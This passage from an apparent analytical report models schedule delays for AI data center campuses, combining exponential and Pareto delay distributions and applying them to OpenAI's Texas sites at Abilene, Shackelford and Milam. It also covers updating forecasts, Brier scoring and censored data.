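Let the power supply works be on time with probability 0.7. Otherwise their delay, S, follows a Pareto distribution, a power law that starts at a minimum value. Here the minimum is 6 months and the exponent is 1.5. For any d of at least 6 months,

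P(S > d) = 0.3 × (6 ÷ d)^1.5

When the power is late, half of the delays last longer than 9.5 months and the average is 18 months. (The exponent follows the convention in the study of modular projects. The IT study would call it 2.5.)

The building opens no more than d months late only if neither delay exceeds d. If the two delays are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances, so

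P(opening more than d months late) = 1 − [1 − P(B > d)] × [1 − P(S > d)]

The building has a 9.1% chance (e^(−2.4)) of being more than 12 months late, and the power supply has a 10.6% chance (0.3 × 0.5^1.5). The chance that at least one of them is that late is 18.7% (1 − 0.909 × 0.894). For a delay of more than 24 months, the chances are 0.8% for the building and 3.75% for the power supply, which combine to 4.5%.

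| Delay longer than | Building alone | Power supply alone | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54.9% | 30.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 months | 30.1% | 30.0% | 51.1% |
| 12 months | 9.1% | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| 24 months | 0.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 48 months | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The building has a 50% chance of opening by month 26, about an 80% chance by month 32 and a 95% chance by month 43. The mean opening date is month 29, three months after the median, because a few very long delays raise it.

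Which of these dates to plan around depends on the consequences of being wrong. From the same record, ERCOT uses the 180-day delay for grid planning but assumes 365 days when predicting the fee income that funds its operations, because it wants that estimate to be conservative. A tenant with no other source of computing should likewise plan around a later date than one who can rent elsewhere.

The model is probably too pessimistic about short delays. Its 68% chance of a delay longer than three months is much higher than the SynMax estimate reported in Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026), though closer to nPlan's figure of 60% for past projects. Part of the problem is that an exponential distribution makes every building at least slightly late, while three in ten of the data centers in Ansar's older record were on time. Giving the building a 30%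 chance of no delay, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the chance of a delay longer than three months to 57%. The chance of a delay longer than 24 months falls only from 4.5% to 4.3%.

### Why the power supply governs the long delays

In this model, the building and the power supply are about equally likely to cause a delay of more than a year, but the building's chance falls much faster for longer delays. It falls by a factor of 11 between 12 and 24 months, and by a factor of more than 120 between 24 and 48 months. The power supply's chance falls by a factor of only 2.8 each time the delay doubles. When an opening is more than two years late, the power supply is more than two years late in 83% of cases.

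The best way to reduce risk therefore depends on how long a delay the owner most wants to avoid. Halving the building's mean delay to 2.5 months lowers the chance of being over a year late from 18.7% to 11.3%, while halving the chance of late power lowers it only to 13.9%. For delays of more than two years, halving the chance of late power helps more. It lowers the chance of such a delay from 4.5% to 2.7%, while halving the building's mean delay lowers it only to 3.8%.

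Extra slack doesn't help much against a fat tail either. Vazquez uses the same product of probabilities, but adds each task's slack to the delay it can absorb. If the owner schedules the power supply to be ready three months before the building, the power has to be more than 15 months late to delay the opening by more than 12. The chance of a delay over a year falls to 16.0%, and over two years to 3.9%. The same three months of slack would cut the chance of the building work causing a long delay by 45%.

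### How far the answer depends on the inputs

No published record gives the 0.3 or the 1.5 for AI campuses, so a forecaster should vary both. The table shows the chance of opening more than 24 months late, with the building's mean delay fixed at 5 months.

| Chance that power is late | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
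| 50% | 13.2% | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The highest value is about 11 times the lowest. For delays of more than 12 months, the same inputs give probabilities between 10.9% and 31.8%, a factor of three. A forecaster can therefore give a fairly firm probability for a one-year delay but should give a range for a two-year delay.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' exponent for IT schedules is 2.3, after subtracting 1 to match the convention here. Vazquez derives an exponent of 1 for projects whose individual tasks have lognormal delays. That derivation looks doubtful, because in standard extreme value theory the largest of many independent lognormal delays approaches a Gumbel distribution, which has a thin tail. An exponent of 1 would also make the mean delay infinite. It is useful mainly as a stress test for a campus with an unresolved permit.

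The 0.3 is close to the 26% of expected capacity that missed its 2025 dates in Sightline's count. That count includes delays of every kind, which suggests that 0.3 is too high for power alone at an ordinary site. But Patrizio reports that sites with at least some on-site generation make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities and nearly half of announced capacity, so on average they must be roughly nine times as large as the rest, or more. A rate calculated by counting sites would mostly describe small buildings on the grid, and a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant may need a higher figure.

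The calculation also assumes that the building and power delays are independent, which they probably aren't. Correlation between them can make it less likely that any one campus will open late. If a shortage of electricians holds up the hall and the substation for the same 14 months, the campus loses those months only once. If the two delays were as closely linked as possible, the chance of opening over a year late would drop to 10.6%, which is the chance that the power supply alone is that late. If the two long delays never coincided, it would be 19.7%. For delays over two years, the range is only 3.8% to 4.6%, so this correlation hardly matters.

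Long delays are more likely when one delay causes another. Ansar and colleagues describe a transformer shortage that slows a grid connection, forcing the owner to use emergency generators that need new permits. If the building's delay starts only after the power's delay ends, the two add up. The chance of being over a year late then rises to 26.5%, and the chance of being over two years late to 7.1%.

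### Adjusting for the state of the project

These inputs suit a project the forecaster knows little about. The forecaster should change them if the project has a signed connection agreement, a delivered transformer or a builder that has completed ten similar halls. The numbers below are judgments rather than estimates from data, but they show which facts matter most.

| What the forecaster knows | Building's mean delay | Chance that power is late | Over 12 months late | Over 24 months late |
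|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the promise | 5 months | 30% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| No signed power agreement | 5 months | 50% | 25.1% | 7.0% |
| Experienced builder repeating a design | 4 months | 30% | 15.1% | 4.0% |
| Equipment on order, with delivery dates that fit the plan | 4 months | 20% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Power connected for the full load | 5 months | 5% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Power connected, equipment delivered and experienced builder | 3 months | 5% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

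Connecting the power cuts the risk of a two-year delay by more than two thirds, while hiring an experienced builder cuts it by only about an eighth. Experience still helps because, as Ansar told Fierce Network, data centers are similar enough for a builder to reuse one carefully worked-out prototype schedule.

Texas data offer a rough guide for the row with no signed agreement. Utilities there can include a project in their forecasts based on a letter from a company officer, even if the customer hasn't signed a connection agreement. Of the load in these letters that was due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. The rest was late or would never come into service, though some was only two months past its due date, and the power supply wasn't necessarily the cause.

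The forecaster should check equipment lead times before applying a probability distribution. Ansar and colleagues give lead times of two to three years for power transformers. If the owner of the 20-month building orders one on the day construction starts, it will arrive between months 24 and 36, so the building will open at least 4 to 16 months late even if everything else goes well. Unless the owner can find a substitute, the forecaster should replace the promised opening date with the transformer's delivery date plus installation time, and apply the distribution from that date.

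A data center can have a live power connection before its computers are running. ERCOT (2026) counted 5.9 gigawatts of large loads drawing power in April 2026 and another 3.2 gigawatts approved to draw power but not operating, so about a third of the approved load was idle. Some of the idle load may have been approved only recently and still been on schedule, but the rest was presumably idle because its own buildings or equipment weren't ready. That is a reason to leave the building's mean delay at 5 months in the row where only the power is connected.

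Many of the data centers behind the 34% average probably had a grid connection, so lowering that average for a campus that has one would count the advantage twice. The adjustment is safer in the two-part model, where a secure connection changes only the input for the power supply.

ERCOT has faced the same choice between past averages and project details. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) describes two ways to correct ERCOT's 2026 forecast. The first would use satellite images and grid data to find what share of the computing sites due by March 2026 had started, then apply that share to the rest. The second would use Batch Zero, a new study of individual projects. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, although its results would not be ready until mid-August and the historical rate was available immediately.

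Including a project in Batch Zero could help it get power, because ERCOT would plan new transmission around the projects in the study. An outside forecaster has no such influence, and would do better to treat a project's place in the study as good news about that campus's power supply than as a replacement for the historical rate.

### Capacity by phase

The model so far gives the chance that a single building opens by a given date, assuming that it opens eventually. If the chance of cancellation is 10%, the forecaster should multiply every chance of opening by 0.9. Estimating how much of a campus will be running on a given date requires a different calculation.

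A hypothetical campus has four 250-megawatt buildings, due in months 20, 23, 26 and 29. All four depend on one power supply, which is due in month 20 and arrives all at once. Each building's own delay is exponential with a mean of 5 months, and the power supply's delay is modeled as before. The owner's schedule has all 1,000 megawatts running by month 32.

| Building | Promised month | Chance that it is running by month 32 |
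|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 81% |
| Second | 23 | 75% |
| Third | 26 | 62% |
| Fourth | 29 | 40% |

Multiplying each chance by 250 megawatts and adding the results gives an expected capacity of about 647 megawatts. That figure is useful for adding up many campuses, but it describes this one poorly. The chance that all four buildings are running is 21%. The chance that none are is 11%, almost entirely because the shared power supply might be more than a year late. If each building had its own power supply with the same odds of delay, the expected capacity would be the same, but the chance that none are running would fall to about 1%.

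The date a first phase opens is weak evidence of when the last one will. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin opened only about a month later than Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025. Epoch had also forecast that the whole campus would be complete by September 2027, but by November 2026 it had moved that date to the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later. If Microsoft enlarged the plan in the meantime, part of that change reflects a larger project rather than delay.

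Grid planners also need to account for the chance that a campus will draw less power than it requested. Texas data centers due between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the load they had requested, according to Vegas and colleagues. An owner may request power for later phases, or for a peak that the computers seldom reach, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the buildings were missing. Applying it to a building whose cooling and chips are already in place would understate the computing capacity that exists.

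### The first of several campuses

Forecasters of AI progress often care less about when a particular campus will be finished than about when at least one company will have a site of a certain size. A delay at one campus then matters little if another of that size is finished on time.

Take five campuses with the same promised date, each with an 18.7% chance of being more than a year late. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five are over a year late is 0.187^5, or about 0.02%. That is far too confident. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock, such as a credit crisis or a national moratorium, that delays every campus by more than a year. The chance that all five are late becomes

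0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0002 = 5.0%

This is over 200 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shock. Improving the estimates for individual campuses would barely change it.

The shock also raises each campus's own risk from 18.7% to 22.8%, unless the 18.7% already includes it, in which case the joint figure is still about 5.0%. Whether a risk is shared with other campuses doesn't affect the forecast for a single campus, but it almost entirely determines the risk of delay for the first of several to finish.

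Few shocks affect every site equally. If this one only raised each campus's chance of a year-long delay to 60%, the chance that all five were late would be about 0.4%. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the November midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned US capacity at new risk, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (reported in Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Five campuses in Texas would share most of that risk, more than five in different states would. Spreading sites around the country gives less protection against the shortages of skilled labor and equipment described in Martucci (2026), *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

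In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Google's Goodnight (2.0 million), QTS Cedar Rapids (3.5 million) and Meta's Hyperion (3.7 million) to become the world's largest campus in turn, measured by computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its figure for Colossus 2 was 1.1 million. Suppose we want to forecast when any of the three will pass 1.6 million, and each campus's delay past Epoch's date follows the distribution for the 20-month building.

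| Campus | Epoch's date | Open by January 1, 2028 | Open by July 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | October 1, 2027 | 32% | 70% |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 15, 2027 | 18% | 61% |
| Meta Hyperion | January 1, 2028 | 0% | 49% |
| At least one, if independent | | 44% | 94% |
| At least one, with a 5% shared shock | | 42% | 89% |

If the delays are independent, there is an even chance that at least one of the three campuses will open by about January 10, 2028. Goodnight has the earliest date, but alone it doesn't reach even odds until early April. A forecast of the record based only on the leading campus will therefore tend to be too late.

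These delays may be too long for Epoch's dates, because those dates are not company promises and Epoch has already looked at the state of each site. For its past record-holders, Epoch expects to be within three months of the true date 80% of the time. It calls its future dates less certain and thinks new campuses are more likely to slip than to speed up.

The size of the campus is also uncertain. Epoch expects its capacity estimates for record-holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time. For Goodnight, that means roughly 1.5 to 2.6 million chips, so it could open on time and still fall short of the 1.6 million threshold. Epoch's table also shows OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates reaching 2.0 million in January 2028 and New Carlisle reaching 1.7 million that March. Including these two would raise the chance that at least one campus passes the threshold by July,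 but would help little if a shock delayed them all.

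## Updating and scoring the forecast: three Texas campuses

Once a promised date passes without an opening, the forecaster has to estimate how much longer it will take. Three OpenAI campuses in Texas had deadlines in 2026, and outsiders published competing dates for them that spring. Abilene missed its date, the first building in Milam County was due in October, and the first in Shackelford County is due by the end of December.

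### How long a late project has left

Suppose a building is 12 months late because its own construction is unfinished. If that delay, B, is exponential with a mean of 5 months, the chance of waiting more than s further months is

P(B > 12 + s, given B > 12) = e^(−(12 + s)/5) ÷ e^(−12/5) = e^(−s/5)

The 12 months cancel out, so the forecast of the time remaining is the same as it was on the day of the deadline. The building is still expected to take another 5 months on average, with a median of 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 months.

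Now suppose the power supply is the cause, and its delay, S, follows the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. Then

P(S > 12 + s, given S > 12) = (6 ÷ (12 + s))^1.5 ÷ (6 ÷ 12)^1.5 = (12 ÷ (12 + s))^1.5

This is another Pareto distribution, with a minimum of 12 months instead of 6. The mean of a Pareto distribution is its minimum times a ÷ (a − 1), where a is the exponent, here 1.5. The expected total delay is therefore 12 × 3 = 36 months, with 24 still to come. The median total delay is 12 × 2^(1/1.5), or about 19 months, with 7 still to come.

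When a campus is two years late, the expected wait is 48 more months and the median is 14. The outlook gets worse as the delay grows because sites with small problems have mostly opened by then, and a campus that still has no power after two years is more likely to be held up by a lawsuit than by a late delivery.

A forecaster who doesn't know the cause can combine the two delays, as with the 20-month building. If that building is a year late, there is a 57% chance it still lacks power.

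| Cause of the delay so far | Median further wait | Mean further wait | Chance of more than 24 further months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | 3.5 months | 5 months | 0.8% |
| Power supply | 7 months | 24 months | 19% |
| Unknown | 5 months | 16 months | 11% |

The median is the safer figure to publish. If the exponent for the power supply could be anything from 1 to 2.3, the median further wait ranges from 12 months down to about 4 months, while the mean ranges from infinity down to 9 months.

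Evidence from the site should override these figures. If the utility has connected the full load, the Pareto distribution no longer applies. If a regulator has refused a permit, the forecaster should start again from the new application and look up how long that agency usually takes. Cancellation becomes more likely if two images taken months apart show no visible change.

Even good evidence can leave a few months of uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Building 3 at Abilene seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment in January 2026 and looked about three months from operation. Epoch now estimates that the building took more than four months to begin operating.

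### Abilene

The usual baseline for Abilene is a promise of 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. The campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power. The developer, Crusoe, began clearing land in May 2024 and announced in September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live. Epoch dates the second building's full operation to late December, because satellite images from September still showed construction equipment around it.

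On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed the site at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power, with four buildings running and the rest expected in the third quarter. Five days later, Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts, with only two buildings running. It also moved its dates for the next two buildings from April 1 to late May and for the last two from July to November.

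So Epoch had overestimated the existing capacity by a factor of two. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a March image, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch later read this as a sign that the buildings were still starting up.

The new date for Buildings 3 and 4 may also be too early. Crusoe's building permits listed a planned completion date in March, a year after construction began, but Cleanview reported that the buildings were still not online in June. Oracle's public statements establish only that they came online between April 22 and September 10. They therefore overran the one-year plan by between a few percent and about 45%, or by around 15% if Epoch's date of May 23 is right.

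On September 10 an Oracle executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that six of the eight buildings had been "delivered to the customer". Oracle supplies the computers as well as the space, so Epoch reasonably takes this to mean that the chips were ready to use. By contrast, a building that a developer delivers to Oracle may have no chips in it.

Epoch now lists all eight buildings as operational from November 1, a date it extrapolated from Building 3's progress. In late March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in late September. Epoch assumed that Building 3 had started in April, seven months after the September image, and allowed Building 8 about as long. But Epoch's timeline now dates Building 3's start to May 23, eight months after that image. The same reasoning would put Building 8's start in late November, or later if Cleanview's June date for Building 3 is right.

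Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is from July 27, when crews were still fitting out Buildings 5 to 8. In late November, the site history on Baxtel's directory page *OpenAI* still listed September's six buildings as the latest delivery. Directories can easily be out of date, but the evidence for the last two buildings is much weaker than for the first six. The same is true of Abilene's gigawatt of facility power, because six buildings at about 147 megawatts each provide only about 880 megawatts.

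If the last buildings opened on November 1, the campus was four months late on a 25-month plan that began with land clearing, an overrun of 16%. If they were still unfinished in early December, the overrun is already about 20%. The exponential distribution would then give a median opening date in mid-March 2027, because the substation looked complete in July and power is probably not the obstacle. But the buildings had roofs and were being fitted out months ago, which suggests an earlier date, around the turn of the year.

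### Shackelford County

Vantage Data Centers, the developer of the Shackelford campus, announced in August 2025 that it would deliver the first of ten buildings in the second half of 2026. The baseline date is therefore December 31, 2026, and the forecast event is the handover of that building to the tenant.

News reports changed this promise in different ways. W.Media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) reported that the first building would enter service by then, while Tom's Hardware applied the date to the whole 1.4-gigawatt project.

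SynMax's forecast, made in the same analysis as its nationwide warning, also changed as it spread. Wallstreetcn's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026) summarizes the *Financial Times* article that published it. SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, the same date Vantage gave, or at the end of 2027 if work went at the typical pace for similar projects. Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026) gives the same two dates. But index.vn merged them into an "earliest" handover of December 2027, which makes SynMax sound a year more pessimistic than it was.

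The pace of work in April favored the earlier date. SynMax's images from early April showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that by April 14 steel was going up on three buildings and crews were roofing the first.

Vantage's own schedule has since slipped past the deadline. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a completion date of February 15, 2027 for Building 5, the earliest of the ten dates. Epoch calls that building Building 1 because it numbers the buildings in order of completion. The state's Building 1 is a different building, with a completion date of August 11, 2027, which Zabalist's *Vantage DC Abilene* copies from the filing. Zabalist also notes that filed dates are proposed schedules and don't measure progress.

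Epoch adds six months to each filed date for commissioning and installation, so the same filings give very different overruns depending on which event a critic compares with Vantage's deadline. The planned duration in the table is 17 months from the start of land clearing in August 2025, on the assumption that handover comes when construction is complete.

| Event | Expected date | Months after deadline | Schedule overrun |
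|---|---|---|---|
| Handover of the first building | February 15, 2027 | 1.5 | 9% |
| First building in operation | August 15, 2027 | 7.5 | 44% |
| Construction complete on all ten buildings | May 11, 2028 | 16 | 96% |

Only the first row measures what Vantage promised. Nine percent would be a good result for an ordinary data center, but a tenant who expected running computers by New Year would wait until August.

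The power supply is probably not delaying the first building. According to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026), the gas company VoltaGrid received a permit on November 19 for 620 engines with 2,582 megawatts of capacity, after Texas paused such approvals for two months. It replaced a 709-megawatt permit, which would have covered the first three buildings, since each needs about 200 megawatts of facility power. The new permit matters more for the other seven, especially as the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing data center permits.

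Thomas also published an image from October 18 that showed construction well underway. A handover by December 31 would be more than six weeks ahead of the filed schedule, so a forecaster should now give it a low probability, perhaps 10%. A handover in the first half of 2027 looks much more likely than SynMax's typical-pace date at the end of the year.

### Milam County

SynMax also noted slow progress at the 1.2-gigawatt Milam campus, where only one building was under construction in April. But state filings called for only one building by October. Data Center Map describes it as a single-story building with four data halls, costing $470 million and due for completion on October 15.

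The filed schedule was ambitious but not absurd. It allowed 12.5 months from land clearing to a completed building. Adding the six months that Epoch allows at Shackelford puts first operation in mid-April 2027, 18.5 months after land clearing, compared with 16 months for Abilene's first building.

The filed cost at Milam is about $860 per square foot, compared with $2,770 for the first building at Shackelford. One possible reason is that the Milam filing covers less of the electrical and cooling equipment. If so, more work would remain after "completion" at Milam before the computers could run.

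Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* was updated in July, but its latest images are from March, when crews were framing and roofing the first building. Those images can't show whether the October deadline was met, so the forecaster should leave Milam unresolved until an image, inspection record or company statement dates the handover or shows an unfinished building after October 15. If no computers are running this December, that won't show whether the handover was late, because first operation wasn't due until spring.

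Epoch forecasts that the whole Milam campus will be operational at the end of 2028. Other sites have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to get from land clearing to a gigawatt, which suggests a date around January 2028. Epoch added a year to that date because delays are more likely than speedups and the historical sample is unproven. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore treat it as a cautious date rather than a median.

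### How to score the forecasts

SynMax gave no probabilities for its two Shackelford dates, so nobody can score them properly. If the building is handed over in March 2027, SynMax could say its range included the right month, and Vantage's defenders could say the typical-pace estimate was nine months too late.

A tracker that overwrites its old dates will eventually look accurate, even if its early forecasts were wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by recording the baseline, the day of the forecast, the evidence available and several quantiles, which are dates paired with the chance of opening by each. For the 20-month building, these could be month 26 at 50% and month 32 at 80%. Each update should go in a new row so that the earlier forecasts are kept.

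After 20 campuses, about 10 should have opened by their 50% dates and about 16 by their 80% dates. If 12 or fewer opened by their 80% dates, the forecaster was probably overconfident. With well-calibrated forecasts and independent campuses, a count that low would occur only about 3% of the time.

Matching quantiles isn't enough, because a forecaster could do it by giving every campus the same distribution and ignoring what is known about each site. A proper scoring rule also rewards telling the campuses apart, and forecasters get their best expected score under it by reporting what they believe. The simplest example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

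To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Three invented forecasters answer two questions about Abilene. The first is whether all eight buildings were running by June 30, 2026, and it resolves no because fit-out continued into late July. The second is whether at least six were running by September 30, and it resolves yes if Epoch is right about what Oracle means by "delivered."

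| Forecaster | All eight by June 30 | At least six by September 30 | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the promise | 90% | 95% | 0.41 |
| Uses a delay distribution | 20% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Expects long delays everywhere | 5% | 20% | 0.32 |

The second forecaster's score is ((0.2 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)²) ÷ 2 = 0.10. The 20% forecast is close to what the two-part model gives if the building work has a 30% chance of no delay and the power supply has a 70% chance (0.3 × 0.7 = 21%). The third forecaster does better than the one who trusts the promise but worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, who would score 0.25. These forecasts were invented after the results were known, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence for any method.

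The source used to score a forecast should also be independent of it. For example, Epoch's November 1 date for the last Abilene buildings would get a perfect score if it were checked against Epoch's own page.

### Keeping unfinished projects in the sample

A question with a deadline can be scored as soon as the deadline passes, even if the campus is unfinished. Estimating a distribution of delays from past projects is harder, because the final delay of an unfinished campus is unknown. Statisticians call this censored data. If a campus is 12 months late and still unfinished, the estimate should treat its delay as more than 12 months.

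Suppose three campuses opened 2, 4 and 6 months late, and two others are still closed at 12 and 16 months late. If delays are exponential with mean m, each finished campus contributes (1/m)e^(−delay/m) to the likelihood, the probability of the data for a given m. Each unfinished campus contributes only its chance of lasting this long, e^(−delay so far/m). Multiplying the five together gives

L = m^(−3) × e^(−40/m)

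because the five delays add up to 40 months. The likelihood is highest at m = 40 ÷ 3, or 13.3 months. Dropping the unfinished campuses would give a mean of 4 months, and treating their delays so far as final would give 8. A sample of finished projects can therefore make delays look less than a third as long as they are.

Treating a canceled campus as censored assumes that it would otherwise have opened about as late as the rest, which is too optimistic for a project that was canceled because it couldn't get power.

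Epoch AI bases its milestones on images and filings that arrive irregularly, so an opening can also be known only to fall between two dates. For Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene, a careful analyst would enter the whole interval from April 22 to September 10 and use the probability that the buildings opened within it.

### How many campuses would reveal a tail?

Three campuses provide almost no evidence about very long delays. In the two-part model, each has a 4.5% chance of opening more than two years late, so there is an 87% chance that none will. With the thin-tailed building delay alone, that chance is 98%. If all three open within two years of their deadlines, that result favors the thin tail by only about 1.1 to 1.

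The three campuses also aren't independent. They share a customer and a state government, and Shackelford is only 20 kilometers from Abilene. According to Wallstreetcn, SemiAnalysis president Doug O'Laughlin told the *Financial Times* that "OpenAI is effectively competing with itself" for construction workers, who move between its projects for higher wages.

Estimating the tail exponent requires data on many long delays. With n delays in the tail, the standard error of the estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of n. In late November, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers worldwide. If 30% of them had power delays of six months or more, the tail would contain about 30 delays. That would be enough to place a true exponent of 1.5 between 1 and 2, but the chance of a two-year delay could still be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

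Telling an exponent of 1.5 from one of 2.3 at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 43 tail delays, or roughly 140 campuses. Measuring the exponent to within 20% would take about 96 tail delays, or 320 campuses. Showing that the tail follows a power law rather than a lognormal distribution would probably take several hundred tail delays. The IT study had 495 tail observations in its cost data.

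Epoch's sites provide less evidence than their number suggests. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which maps Epoch's data, counted 20 of 96 sites as still under construction on November 18, so about a fifth of the sample would be censored. Many sites have no public baseline date, and some are under 50 megawatts. Long delays also take years to observe, since a campus due in 2026 can't be recorded as four years late until 2030.
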